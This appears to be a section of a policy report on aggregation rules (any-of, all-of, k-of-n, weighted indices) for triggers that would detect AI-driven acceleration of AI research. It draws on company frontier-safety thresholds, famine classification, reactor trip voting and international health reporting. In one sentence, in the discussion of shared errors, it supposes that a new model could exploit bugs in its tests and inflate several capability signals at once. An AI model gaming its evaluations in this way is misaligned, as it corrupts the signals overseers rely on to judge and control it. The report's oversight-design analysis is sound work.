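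### Hidden "or" and "and" in company thresholds

Published thresholds rarely name their aggregation rule, so a designer who wants to copy one has to work out its logical form. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, in the April 2025 text, looks like a plain any-of rule with two indicators. The leading indicator is a research-scientist agent of superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is a "generational" improvement in a model, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one-fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The lagging indicator therefore contains an "and":

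$$\text{Critical} = A \ \text{or}\ (B \ \text{and}\ C)$$

Here *A* is the superhuman agent, *B* is the fivefold speed and *C* is the requirement that this speed lasts.

Condition *C* prevents one lucky release from firing the trigger, but it also adds a long delay. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is one model generation every four weeks. If "several months" means four months, about four generations will have appeared before the lagging indicator fires, and AI will have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate (author's arithmetic).

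The "or" matters because either indicator could be met without the other. The framework offers both as definitions of fully automated AI research, but a fivefold speedup doesn't require full automation. By Amdahl's law, research would speed up fivefold if AI cut the time for 80% of the work to almost nothing and people did the other 20% at their old pace (author's arithmetic). A company might also build a superhuman research agent but miss the fivefold speedup because it has too little computing power to run the experiments the agent proposes.

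A critique of this threshold, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that both indicators fire too late. By the time a model does research better than the best humans, little time is left to respond, and the lagging indicator uses a multiple of five, whereas Anthropic used two. It adds that OpenAI defines neither "generational improvement" nor "several months", and that nobody outside the company checks the result. These strong objections show that an any-of rule gives early warning only if at least one of its thresholds is low enough for a model to cross early.

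The critique proposes halting when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This would remove the vague terms, but two months is about 330 working hours, roughly 20 times the length at which METR considered measurements on its earlier task suite unreliable (author's arithmetic).

OpenAI may change the wording. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update as the framework OpenAI had used to judge the model. The company was still using the "High" and "Critical" levels on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published later that month, describes new safety cases and a safety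 review before a model moves to the next stage, which suggests the procedure around the thresholds has already changed. The April 2025 text is therefore best treated as a published example that OpenAI intends to replace.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the first if its use in AI development makes progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. A model can reach either level without the other, and each level has its own security recommendation. Each level is also an all-of rule with two conditions. The acceleration level requires that progress speed up and that AI be the cause. The automation level requires both full automation and comparable cost, so a model that could replace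 a team at ten times the cost would not qualify, even though a company might pay that much to move faster.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a single threshold for AI research, which a model reached if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or cause a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, the growth of effective compute. The March 2025 version split this into two separate thresholds.

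| Level | Condition | Minimum security | Written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automates an entry-level researcher's work | Protection against non-state attackers | Required |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerates effective scaling | Protection against state-level attackers | Expected |

After the split, either condition still leads to the written case, so that rule remains any-of, but protection against state-level attackers now depends on acceleration alone. A designer can split a rule this way whenever two signals need different responses, instead of forcing them into one decision.

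The acceleration level also contains an "or", because Anthropic would consider it reached if the company "observed or projected" two years' worth of progress within a single year. The level could be triggered early by a projection but would be triggered late by an observation. Anthropic estimated that effective compute normally grows about 35-fold per year, by multiplying 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. Over two years, that is about 1,200-fold growth, which the policy rounds to 1,000.

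The largest of those three factors is more training compute. A spending boom could therefore meet the numerical test even if AI contributed nothing, although the threshold's heading refers to a model's ability to "cause" the acceleration. Anthropic changed the wording again in 2026.

### Thresholds without an aggregation rule

Clymer and colleagues give more precise definitions than the companies do, but no rule for acting on them. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking. A company reaches the paper's first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. By the paper's test, this has happened if the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

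The paper lists several indicators for this threshold, including how much code agents write, how well they handle tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful staff find them. It doesn't specify how many indicators must change, or by how much. A reader could apply any of the four aggregation rules to them.

The second threshold is an all-of definition with four parts. AI agents must be able to improve AI rapidly (for example, within a year), to catastrophic capabilities, with little compute and little human assistance. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little compute" is defined generously, as anything below 100 times what leading developers use for training. "Little human assistance" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

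Whether all four parts are necessary depends on the danger the designer has in mind. Clymer and colleagues worry about thieves who steal an AI system and improve it without a research staff, and the limits on compute and human help are reasonable for that danger. They also worry that governments will fall behind as capabilities grow. For that danger, the limits exclude important cases, such as a large company that could reach the same capabilities within a year using hundreds of expert researchers and huge data centres.

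The indicators for the second threshold include those for the first, along with the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much AI helps staff, and growth on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities. The paper proposes no specific metric because evidence about future acceleration is hard to specify in advance. It describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They can serve as target conditions, but a designer still has to choose the signals and the rule for combining them.

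In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and "which configurations call for stronger safeguards". Asking about configurations implies that the danger depends on a combination of features. A trigger would still need to specify which features must be present together and which would be enough alone.

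### An all-of rule with a record

Famine monitoring has used an all-of rule for years, with consequences that people can examine. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale of hunger that United Nations agencies, governments and aid organisations use together. An area is in famine, the worst classification, when it passes three thresholds:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
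- at least 30% of young children suffer from acute malnutrition
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

The case for requiring all three thresholds is strong because each can be met without a famine. Household surveys can exaggerate a food shortage, disease can cause malnutrition where food is available, and war can raise the death rate. Requiring all three guards against overuse of the word "famine", which matters because a declaration draws attention and money that other crises also need.

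Mortality causes most of the delay. People go hungry and become malnourished before they die, so the mortality threshold is usually the last one crossed. It is also the hardest to measure, because civil registration often breaks down in a crisis and survey teams must ask families about recent deaths in places that may be too dangerous to visit.

The survey method adds a further lag. Suppose families report deaths over the past 90 days while the death rate rises steadily. The survey average then equals the true rate 45 days earlier. In an area of one million people, at least 9,000 would die between the day the true rate crossed the threshold and the day the survey average did (author's arithmetic).

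Critics therefore say that a famine declaration often confirms a disaster instead of warning of one. Aid agencies often cite Somalia in 2011, where they estimate that about half of the roughly 260,000 deaths came before the declaration. Defenders of the IPC reply that governments and donors should act at the lower phases, well before famine. The scale is meant to work that way, but the critics are objecting to donors who wait for a famine declaration.

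Another criticism of all-of rules is that whoever controls the data can block the trigger. If a government or an armed group keeps survey teams out, the mortality figure is missing and a strict all-of rule cannot be met, so the people responsible for a famine can prevent its declaration. An all-of trigger for AI could have the same problem, because companies hold the staff surveys and compute records and could block the trigger by withholding one signal.

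The IPC addresses this with a category called "famine with reasonable evidence", formerly "famine likely". It applies when reliable evidence shows that an area has passed two of the three thresholds and analysts conclude from other evidence that it has probably passed the third. This is still an all-of rule, because analysts must believe that all three conditions hold, but it sets a lower standard of proof for one of them. The IPC used this category for Gaza Governorate in August 2025, when direct mortality data were incomplete.

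Inference makes the decision easier to dispute. Israel's government rejected the Gaza classification and accused the IPC of lowering its standards, partly because the analysts had used a 15% malnutrition threshold based on children's arm measurements. The IPC replied that its guidance already contained that threshold. An AI trigger that allows inference should likewise specify beforehand who may make the inference and what evidence they may use, because a company facing a pause would have a strong reason to challenge it.

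Anthropic's 2025 policy went further than the IPC in handling missing evidence. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, several weeks before it concluded that the model had them. A strict all-of rule treats a missing reading as evidence of safety, the IPC lets analysts estimate it, and Anthropic's policy treated it as a warning. Under Anthropic's version, a company gains nothing by withholding data, but failed tests alone will cause some false alarms.

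### A test of necessity

Before joining signals with "and", the designer should ask of each one whether AI could be substantially speeding up AI development without it.

For a long time horizon, the answer is probably yes. A company could run many agents on short tasks and have people assemble the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. These figures measure effort, so they don't prove that research is faster, but they show how a company could use a lot of AI labour without giving any agent a very long task.

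The same report gives a reason not to require AI to choose the direction of research, a signal that many people would consider essential. High-level planning by agents remained rare at OpenAI, yet the company said that agents were helping to speed up its research. Full autonomy is also a poor requirement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", so an all-of trigger that required it would not have fired, however much people and agents together had accelerated the work.

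Agent compute share is not necessary either, since efficient agents could do more research with a smaller share. Faster growth in a company's capability comes closest to being necessary, because a large acceleration must eventually produce better models. But the measured growth rate can lag by months or miss models that the company uses only internally.

For example, the IPC's definition of famine includes deaths, so the mortality condition is necessary, but the mortality figure can be late or missing while people are dying. If a signal passes the first question, the designer should therefore also ask whether the target condition could hold while the signal's reading was late, missing or below its threshold. If the answer to either question is yes, an all-of rule that includes the signal will miss that case.

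## Using k-of-n rules

A k-of-n trigger can tolerate some late or missing readings and some false positives, whereas one late or missing reading keeps an all-of trigger from firing and one false positive sets off an any-of trigger. A k-of-n rule is therefore useful when no signal is necessary for an acceleration and none is reliable enough to fire the trigger alone. Engineers have used such rules for decades to shut down dangerous machinery, and governments use one to decide which disease outbreaks to report.

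### Voting in industrial safety systems

Nuclear reactors and chemical plants have automatic systems that shut them down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers call the shutdown a trip. Each sensor and its wiring form a channel, and each channel's output counts as a vote for or against a trip.

A channel can fail in two ways. *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, gives the example of a switch that shuts down the plant when its circuit opens. If the wiring breaks, the plant shuts down unnecessarily, which is called a spurious trip. If the contacts weld together, the switch can't shut down the plant, and nobody may notice until an emergency. The table uses Kenexis' figures to compare four arrangements of identical switches; the ratios are this report's own calculations.

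| Rule | Probability of failing to act when needed | Spurious trips compared with one switch |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 3.3% | 1 |
| 1-of-2 | 0.14% | 2 |
| 2-of-2 | 6.6% | about 1/1,550 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.43% | about 1/520 |

Adding a second switch reduces one type of error but doubles the other. The 2-of-3 rule ranks second on both types, but does far better than a single switch on each. If one faulty channel wrongly votes for a trip, the plant keeps running unless a second channel also votes for it. If one channel is stuck, the other two can still trip the plant.

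This is why *Reactor Protection System of PWR Design Analysis* describes 2-of-3 and 2-of-4 as the usual choices for reactors. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) also calls 2-of-3 common in the process industry. Rushton's *The Selection of Trip System Configuration* adds the practical reason that technicians can test one channel without disarming the system.

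Spurious trips can also make a plant less safe. Rushton notes that shutting down and starting up are generally more hazardous than steady operation. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that operators who lose trust in a safety system may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Ye also notes that the international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the maximum acceptable rate of spurious trips for each safety function. An AI trigger should have a similar limit on false triggers, which the published company thresholds discussed earlier lack.

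Reactor designers sometimes use rules other than 2-of-3. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2004) describes two ways of tripping a reactor after its turbine stops. One requires low oil pressure on two of three switches. The other requires all four turbine valves to register as closed, and the NRC doesn't require it to work if one channel has failed. This is acceptable because the plant can survive the loss of its turbine and a separate pressure trip protects the core. A designer of AI triggers could likewise accept a fragile all-of rule, provided another trigger already covers the serious danger.

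Industrial figures look better than an AI trigger could achieve, partly because a false vote in a plant doesn't last long. Rushton's model assumes that an alarm reveals the false vote immediately, so technicians can repair the channel before a second one fails. A misleading staff survey, by contrast, could go unnoticed for a year. The rules for an AI trigger should therefore require an investigation whenever only one signal fires, even though one vote isn't enough for the main response.

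### Choosing n and k

Because a false alarm takes *k* wrong signals and a missed warning takes *n* − *k* + 1, a designer who wants to tolerate *f* false firings and *s* silent failures should choose

$$k = f + 1, \qquad n = f + s + 1$$

Setting both *f* and *s* to 1 gives 2-of-3, the smallest rule that tolerates one error of either kind. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth or fifth signal, using the same illustrative hit rate of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.1 as before (author's arithmetic).

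| Rule | False firings tolerated | Silent failures tolerated | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | 0.896 | 0.028 |
| 2-of-4 | 1 | 2 | 0.973 | 0.052 |
| 3-of-4 | 2 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.004 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 0.942 | 0.009 |

With four signals, no threshold sits midway between 1-of-4 and 4-of-4, so the designer has to decide whether false alarms or missed detections matter more. A trigger for an outside audit could use 2-of-4, and a trigger for a pause in training could use 3-of-4.

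The NRC's specifications require a fourth signal in a case where one fault could both cause an emergency and disable a signal meant to detect it. To detect low water in a steam generator, they require three channels if the sensors serve only the safety system, but four if they also feed the system that controls the water level. In the second case, a faulty sensor could make the control system let the water fall and also keep its own channel from signaling for a shutdown. With a 2-of-4 rule, one more channel can fail and the remaining two can still shut down the reactor.

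An AI company could make the same mistake with agent compute share. Suppose its accounts classify some agents' work as overhead, so the measured share is too low. Managers who rely on that number might give agents more computing power, which would speed up the research without triggering the signal. A designer should assume that a signal the company also uses for planning may fail when it matters.

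More signals cost more to collect, and Rushton reports that designers of plant trips normally consider no more than three channels. He also finds 1-of-3 rarely worthwhile for purely financial risks, because a third channel adds little when channels fail together. The right *n* is therefore the number of signals with separate sources of error, which may be much smaller than the number of indicators on a company's dashboard.

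### When signals share an error

The figures so far assume that each signal errs independently. Suppose instead that a common fault makes all three signals fire falsely in 5% of ordinary reviews. The trigger then fires in those 5%, and in the remaining 95% it has its usual false-alarm rate *q*:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 0.05 + 0.95\,q$$

In this calculation, each signal's own false-alarm rate also rises, from 0.1 to 0.145. To isolate the effect of sharing a fault, the last column of the table keeps each signal's rate at 0.1 and assumes that the shared fault causes half of that signal's false alarms (illustrative; author's arithmetic).

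| Rule | Independent errors | Common fault added | Common fault, single signals still at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 0.271 | 0.307 | 0.192 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.077 | 0.058 |
| All-of | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

The all-of rule's false-alarm rate rises the most, about fiftyfold, because a common fault can set off all the signals together. No choice of *k* can bring the rate below 5%, nor can adding a fourth or fifth signal with the same fault. The any-of rule has a lower false-alarm rate in the last column than with independent errors, because signals that give false alarms at the same time set off the trigger only once.

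If a common fault silences all three signals in 5% of accelerations, the share of accelerations missed rises from 0.8% to 5.8% under the any-of rule and from 10.4% to 14.9% under the 2-of-3 rule (author's arithmetic).

Engineers have a formula for this problem. Ye's version, which agrees with Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, gives the spurious trip rate of a 2-of-3 system as

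$$6(1-\beta)^2\lambda^2 D + \beta\lambda$$

Here *λ* is the rate at which one channel fails spuriously, *D* is the time it takes to repair, and *β* is the share of failures that hit every channel at once. The first term covers separate failures in which a second channel fails before anyone has repaired the first. The second term covers faults shared by all channels. For 2-of-2, the formula is the same except that the 6 becomes a 2.

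Kenexis' figures match this formula with a repair time of about 72 hours and no common faults. If 5% of failures were common, the spurious trip rate would rise from 1/520 of the single-switch rate to about 1/19 under 2-of-3, and from 1/1,550 to about 1/20 under 2-of-2 (author's arithmetic, taking Kenexis' rates as hourly). The two rules would then have almost the same rate. Ye therefore gives a shorter formula, *βλ*, for every rule that needs at least two votes.

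Faults shared by several signals can also appear suddenly. According to an NRC report on computer-based reactor protection, engineers could usually assume that such faults in older analog systems came from slow processes such as corrosion. The NRC no longer considers that assumption true for systems with software. Signals of AI progress resemble the newer systems, because a new model that exploits bugs in its tests could raise the time horizon and the capability index in the same week.

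The simplest remedy is to count signals from one source as one vote. Suppose a trigger uses five signals, and three of them are benchmarks that share a fault with a 5% chance of occurring. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, that fault sets off the trigger even if neither of the other signals fires, and the false-alarm rate is 0.058. Instead, the three benchmarks could share one vote, cast when at least two of them fire, and the trigger could require two votes out of three. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.024 and reduces the hit rate only from 0.942 to 0.927 (illustrative; author's arithmetic).

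Deciding what counts as one source is harder. Rushton distinguishes channels that are copies of each other from channels that measure a different variable or use a different method, and only the second kind offers much protection against shared faults. A staff survey and agents' share of compute measure different things, but the same company supplies both. If they count as one source, a trigger that combines them with a set of benchmarks has only two votes and can't use a 2-of-3 rule. An outside auditor who reads the compute records directly could restore the third vote.

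The counting can also fail. Reliabilityweb's *Why a single safety controller failure triggered a gas turbine trip* describes a turbine that shut down when one of its three controllers failed, even though it used a 2-of-3 rule. The rule tolerates one failure only if the voting, the synchronisation between controllers and the communications all work. If a single office collects every reading for an AI trigger, one error there could corrupt them all. Synchronisation matters too, because a survey from last winter and a time horizon from this month may describe different models.

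### A two-of-four rule in public health

The International Health Regulations, a treaty among nearly all the world's governments, contain a k-of-n rule that researchers have tested. Under Annex 2, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of an event if it answers yes to any two of four questions. CDC's *International Health Regulations*, from the US public health agency, lists them:

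- Does the event do serious harm to public health?
- Is it unusual, or did nobody expect it?
- Is there a real chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Are other countries likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

Under the rule, a country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify the WHO, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*.

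*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the rule on 175 past events, such as the appearance of new pathogens and of drug resistance. One investigator answered the four questions for each event using only information available at the time. Three experts, who didn't know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight how serious and unusual the event had been and whether it had led to international spread or restrictions.

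The rule caught 44 of the 46 events that the experts considered an international concern, a hit rate of about 96%. It also flagged 80 of the other 129, a false-alarm rate of 62%. The experts' verdict itself depended on agreement with at least two of the four statements, so the study shows how well early answers predict later ones but can't show whether two is the right number of votes.

A false-alarm rate of 62% is about twelve times that of the illustrative 2-of-4 rule above, probably because of the questions themselves. If all four were independent and equally loose, each would have to produce a false yes about 46% of the time to give that rate. Under the same assumptions, requiring three yes answers would cut the false-alarm rate to about 25%, but the hit rate would fall to about 76% (author's arithmetic). Edelstein and colleagues recommend defining "serious" and "unusual" more precisely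 instead. They don't consider the false alarms a major concern as long as few events reach the WHO this way, because missing a real emergency would be much worse.

A rule's results also depend on the people who apply it. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent ten fictitious events to the national offices responsible for notification, and 142 replied. A panel of seven experts considered five of the events notifiable and four not, and disagreed about the tenth. The median office correctly classified four of the five notifiable events but only two of the four that were not notifiable.

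Of the offices, 64% broke the any-two rule at least once, but their judgement worked better than counting would have. If every office had simply counted its own yes answers, the median office would have correctly cleared only one of the four harmless events and would not have caught significantly more of the notifiable ones.

But respondents had nothing at stake in a survey about fictitious events. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, asked 133 offices what worried them about telling the WHO early. Of these, 28% worried about media attention and 18% about unnecessary restrictions on trade or travel. An AI company facing a pause would have much stronger reasons to decide that two votes don't count. If a trigger allows someone to overrule the count, that person should not work for the company.

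### Missing readings

A reading can be missing because the company withholds it, redacts it in a published report, or gets a result beyond the range of the test. A 2-of-3 rule must specify in advance how to count a missing reading. If it counts as fired, only one of the other two signals has to fire, so the rule becomes 1-of-2. If it counts as not fired, both have to fire, so the rule becomes 2-of-2.

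| Third reading (illustrative; author's arithmetic) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Available (2-of-3) | 0.896 | 0.028 |
| Missing, counted as fired (1-of-2) | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Missing, counted as silent (2-of-2) | 0.64 | 0.01 |

These figures apply only when readings go missing by accident. The comparison is very different when a developer controls the data and can choose when to withhold it.

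If a missing signal counts as silent, the developer can publish agent compute share when it is low and withhold it when it is high. That signal then never fires, so the trigger permanently becomes a 2-of-2 rule, which misses 36% of accelerations. A developer that controls two of the signals can prevent the trigger from ever firing.

If missing counts as fired, as under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the same developer gains nothing by withholding a high reading and has a reason to publish low ones. If it withholds only high readings, the trigger behaves like the full 2-of-3 rule, with a false-alarm rate of 0.028. The rate rises to 0.19 only when readings are missing by accident. Withholding two signals fires the trigger immediately, so the developer has a strong reason to keep its records in order. It may still be tempted to publish a misleadingly low figure, which only an outside check can address.

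Nuclear regulators have faced the same choice with broken channels, which operators can either bypass or set to "tripped". B&WOG, a group of reactor owners, described a system that normally uses a 2-of-4 rule. Bypassing a broken channel changes the rule to 2-of-3. The NRC allowed this for 48 hours, after which operators had to set the channel to "tripped", leaving a 1-of-3 rule. The owners wanted to be allowed to bypass it indefinitely, arguing that this was in the interest of plant safety. At another plant, Callaway, the NRC let operation continue with certain broken channels only if operators set them to "tripped" within six hours.

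A time limit would suit an AI trigger as well. A missing reading could count as silent until the next scheduled review and as fired from then on. This would give a company time to repair a failed measurement without letting it keep the signal silent indefinitely. Judging by the owners' request, companies will probably ask for missing readings to count as silent permanently, and they may have respectable reasons. Counting a missing reading as silent is also less risky with four signals, because bypassing one leaves a working 2-of-3 rule.

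Readings can be missing for innocent reasons. Anema and colleagues found that 95% of the national health offices had access to data on new types of influenza, but only 29% had data on radioactive spills. A government that knows too little to answer the four questions can consult the WHO confidentially about how to assess the event further. A rule could similarly require an AI developer with a missing reading to consult the regulator. But a consultation doesn't have to end in a decision, so without a deadline it would have the same effect as counting the signal as not having fired.

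Redaction is easier to handle because a k-of-n rule needs only a yes or no from each signal. An auditor who has seen the confidential figure for agent compute share can report whether it exceeds 25% without revealing the figure. If the company won't allow even that, the reading should count as withheld.

When a result is beyond the range of a test, the threshold determines whether the result can show that the signal has fired. Suppose a time-horizon test can report only "at least 16 hours". If the threshold is eight hours, the signal has fired. If the threshold is 40 hours, the result doesn't show whether the signal has fired, but counting it as fired is safer because the model has become too capable for the test to measure. It is better to choose a threshold within the test's range.

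### The objection to equal votes

Giving each signal an equal vote discards information about how strong the evidence is. With a threshold of 8 hours, time horizons of 9 and 90 hours each count as one vote. Three readings just below their thresholds add no votes, although together they may be more worrying than two readings barely above their thresholds and a third near zero.

K-of-n rules also give each signal the same weight, however reliable it is. In the study by Edelstein and colleagues, investigators' answers matched the experts' later judgement 50% of the time on whether an event was serious, 58% on whether it was unusual, 81% on international spread and 96% on travel or trade restrictions. The 96% may overstate how well investigators judged restrictions, since restrictions are probably rare and an investigator could score well by nearly always answering no. All four answers counted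 equally, so the two least reliable were enough to require a notification.

The usual reply is that equal votes need less calibration. The designer has to choose a threshold for each signal and a value of *k*, but doesn't have to estimate how much more one signal is worth than another. Weighted votes need that estimate, and there is no record of past accelerations to base it on. With only three signals, moderate differences in weight may not matter. If any two weights reach the required total and no single weight does, the weighted vote always makes the same decision as a 2-of-3 rule.

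This reply is convincing about weights but less so about thresholds, which still need calibration. Half of the offices that Anema and colleagues surveyed wanted numerical thresholds for specific diseases to help them answer the four questions. An AI trigger that gave one vote to "a serious research speedup" would cause the same arguments, whatever the value of *k*. Precise thresholds also let the designer handle a weak signal without weighting it, by raising its threshold until it rarely fires falsely. Alternatively, the designer can drop the signal and accept a smaller *n*.

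## Using a weighted index

A weighted index includes how far each reading is above or below its threshold, which equal voting leaves out. However, the designer must decide how much of one signal is equivalent to a given amount of another.

### Building the index

Hours, multiples and percentages can't be added together, so the designer first puts the signals on a common scale. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes a common method, min-max scaling:

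$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{reading} - \text{lowest value}}{\text{highest value} - \text{lowest value}}$$

An index that ranks countries can use the lowest and highest values in the data as the ends of each scale. A trigger that follows one developer has no such group, so the designer must choose both ends.

Suppose the time horizon runs from 1 to 64 hours, research speedup from 1 to 3, and agent compute share from 0 to 50%. The time horizon is scored by its logarithm, so that every doubling counts the same. Going from 1 to 64 hours takes six doublings and reaching 8 hours takes three, so 8 hours scores 0.5. The other signal thresholds used earlier, a speedup of 2 and a share of 25%, also score 0.5. The earlier readings of 10 hours, a speedup of 1.6 and a share of 30% score 0.55, 0.30 and 0.60.

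Next the designer chooses weights that add up to 1, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

$$I = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

With equal weights, the readings give an index of 0.48, just below a threshold of 0.5. If the speedup's weight falls below about 28% and the other two signals share the rest equally, the same readings fire the trigger (author's arithmetic).

The scale can matter more than the weights. If the designer scores the time horizon by hours instead of doublings, 10 hours scores 0.14 and the index drops to 0.35. On that scale, going from 1 hour to 2 adds only as much to the score as going from 63 to 64.

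The last step is to set a threshold for the index, which has no natural unit. One way is to write down a few hypothetical situations that should only just fire the trigger, score them, and check whether their scores are about the same. If they aren't, the weights or scales probably don't reflect what the committee believes.

Most indices use equal weights. The OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) says that this can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for the weights. Equal weighting also gives a subject more influence if more indicators measure it. If a trigger has four equally weighted signals and two are benchmark results, benchmarks make up half of the index. The handbook advises against judging such double counting by correlation alone. In one index, the share of firms using the internet and the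 share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they arguably measured different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

The OECD points out that giving more weight to better data favours whatever is easy to measure. In an AI trigger, this weighting would favour the time horizon, which has the longest public record, over agent compute share, which is closer to what a company does with its agents.

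Because many of these choices are judgements, the OECD recommends repeating the calculation with other scales, weights and aggregation methods, with measurement error added, and with individual indicators left out. The equal-weight index of 0.48 becomes 0.58 without the speedup, 0.45 without the time horizon and 0.43 without the compute share. Measurement error can change it about as much. If the interval around the 10-hour reading is proportionally as wide as the one METR gave for the best public models in May 2026, the index could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.61 (author's arithmetic), so reporting only 0.48 would overstate its precision.

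### Weights as exchange rates

People usually give the largest weight to the signal they consider most important. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that this misreads what weights do in an additive index. They ask how much of one variable must be added to make up for losing one unit of another, so that the index stays the same. For variables *j* and *r*, the answer is the ratio of the index's sensitivities to the two:

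$$S_{jr} = \frac{\partial I/\partial x_j}{\partial I/\partial x_r} = \frac{w_j}{w_r}$$

The weights are therefore exchange rates, and in an additive index the rate is the same whether the readings are high or low.

In the illustrative index with equal weights, one doubling of the time horizon raises the index as much as a 0.33 increase in the speedup or an increase of 8.3 percentage points in compute share. If the designer extends the compute scale to run from 0 to 100% and keeps the same weights, a doubling becomes equivalent to 16.7 points of compute share (author's arithmetic). Someone who thought of the weights as measures of importance would not notice that the index had changed.

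Munda and Nardo give the example of a sustainability index in which one percentage point of protected species is worth €100 million of GDP. If the statisticians switch to GDP per person, they must change the weight to express the equivalent trade. Even if they scale the figures against the leading country, the required exchange rate still changes by a factor of about three. They argue that a weight can't measure importance, because importance belongs to the variable itself and the weight depends on the variable's units.

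They regard the trade-off method as the only consistent way to set additive weights. People compare two cases that differ in only two variables, and adjust one of those variables until they consider the cases equal. With *n* variables, *n* − 1 such comparisons and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 are enough to calculate every weight.

A committee might decide that a doubling of the time horizon is as worrying as a 0.25 rise in the speedup or a 10-percentage-point rise in the compute share. On the scales above, this gives weights of 0.32 for the time horizon, 0.42 for the speedup and 0.26 for the compute share (illustrative; author's arithmetic). If the same committee instead divided 100 points among the signals by importance, a method the OECD calls budget allocation, it would probably produce different weights, and nobody would know what trade-offs between signals they implied.

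Munda and Nardo add that the trade-off method can't be applied if the scores are uncertain, which would rule it out for AI. That seems too strict for a trigger, since a committee can compare hypothetical cases whose scores are exact by assumption. Uncertainty about the real scores is a separate problem, which choosing good weights doesn't solve.

### How much one signal can make up for another

Additive indices are compensatory, meaning that a high enough reading on one signal can make up for a low reading on another. Designers can limit this by replacing the weighted sum (the arithmetic mean, when weights are equal) with the geometric mean (for three signals, the cube root of their product) or the minimum score. The table compares the three methods on two illustrative profiles.

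| Profile | Coding | Speedup | Compute share | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the arithmetic mean fires on both profiles, while the geometric mean and the minimum fire only on B. On the scales above, profile A describes a company whose AI has a time horizon of about 52 hours and whose research runs 2.2 times as fast, but which uses only 7.5% of its computing power for research agents. The corresponding figures for profile B are about 10 hours, 2.1 times and 27.5% (author's arithmetic).

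Under the arithmetic mean, A would fire the trigger even with no research agents, because its other two scores alone bring the index to 0.52. Under the geometric mean, a perfect coding score of 1 would still leave A at 0.45, too low to fire the trigger, but raising the compute share from 7.5% to 11% would be enough (author's arithmetic).

Voting rules can also be expressed with these scores. Each signal's threshold corresponds to a score of 0.5 here, so requiring the lowest score to be at least 0.5 gives the all-of rule. Applying the same requirement to the highest score gives the any-of rule, and applying it to the middle score gives the 2-of-3 rule. A has a middle score of 0.60, so it fires a 2-of-3 trigger, but it does not fire the geometric-mean trigger. A geometric index can therefore be stricter than a vote, although people often think of an index as more lenient.

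Whether A or B deserves a response depends on what a low compute share means. In A, the company has capable AI that it barely uses for research but could start using next month. A should probably trigger an early response such as an audit, which favours the arithmetic mean. A pause in training is harder to justify while the agents are mostly idle.

The choice also affects companies' incentives. The OECD notes that a geometric mean gives a country more incentive to improve its weakest area, because improvements there raise its score most. A company that wants to avoid a trigger wants a low score, so a geometric mean gives it the most reason to hold down its lowest reading. If it reports an agent compute share below about 7%, the index stays under 0.5 even when coding and speedup both score 0.95 (author's arithmetic). A designer who chooses the geometric mean therefore needs an outside check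 on any signal the company could keep near zero.

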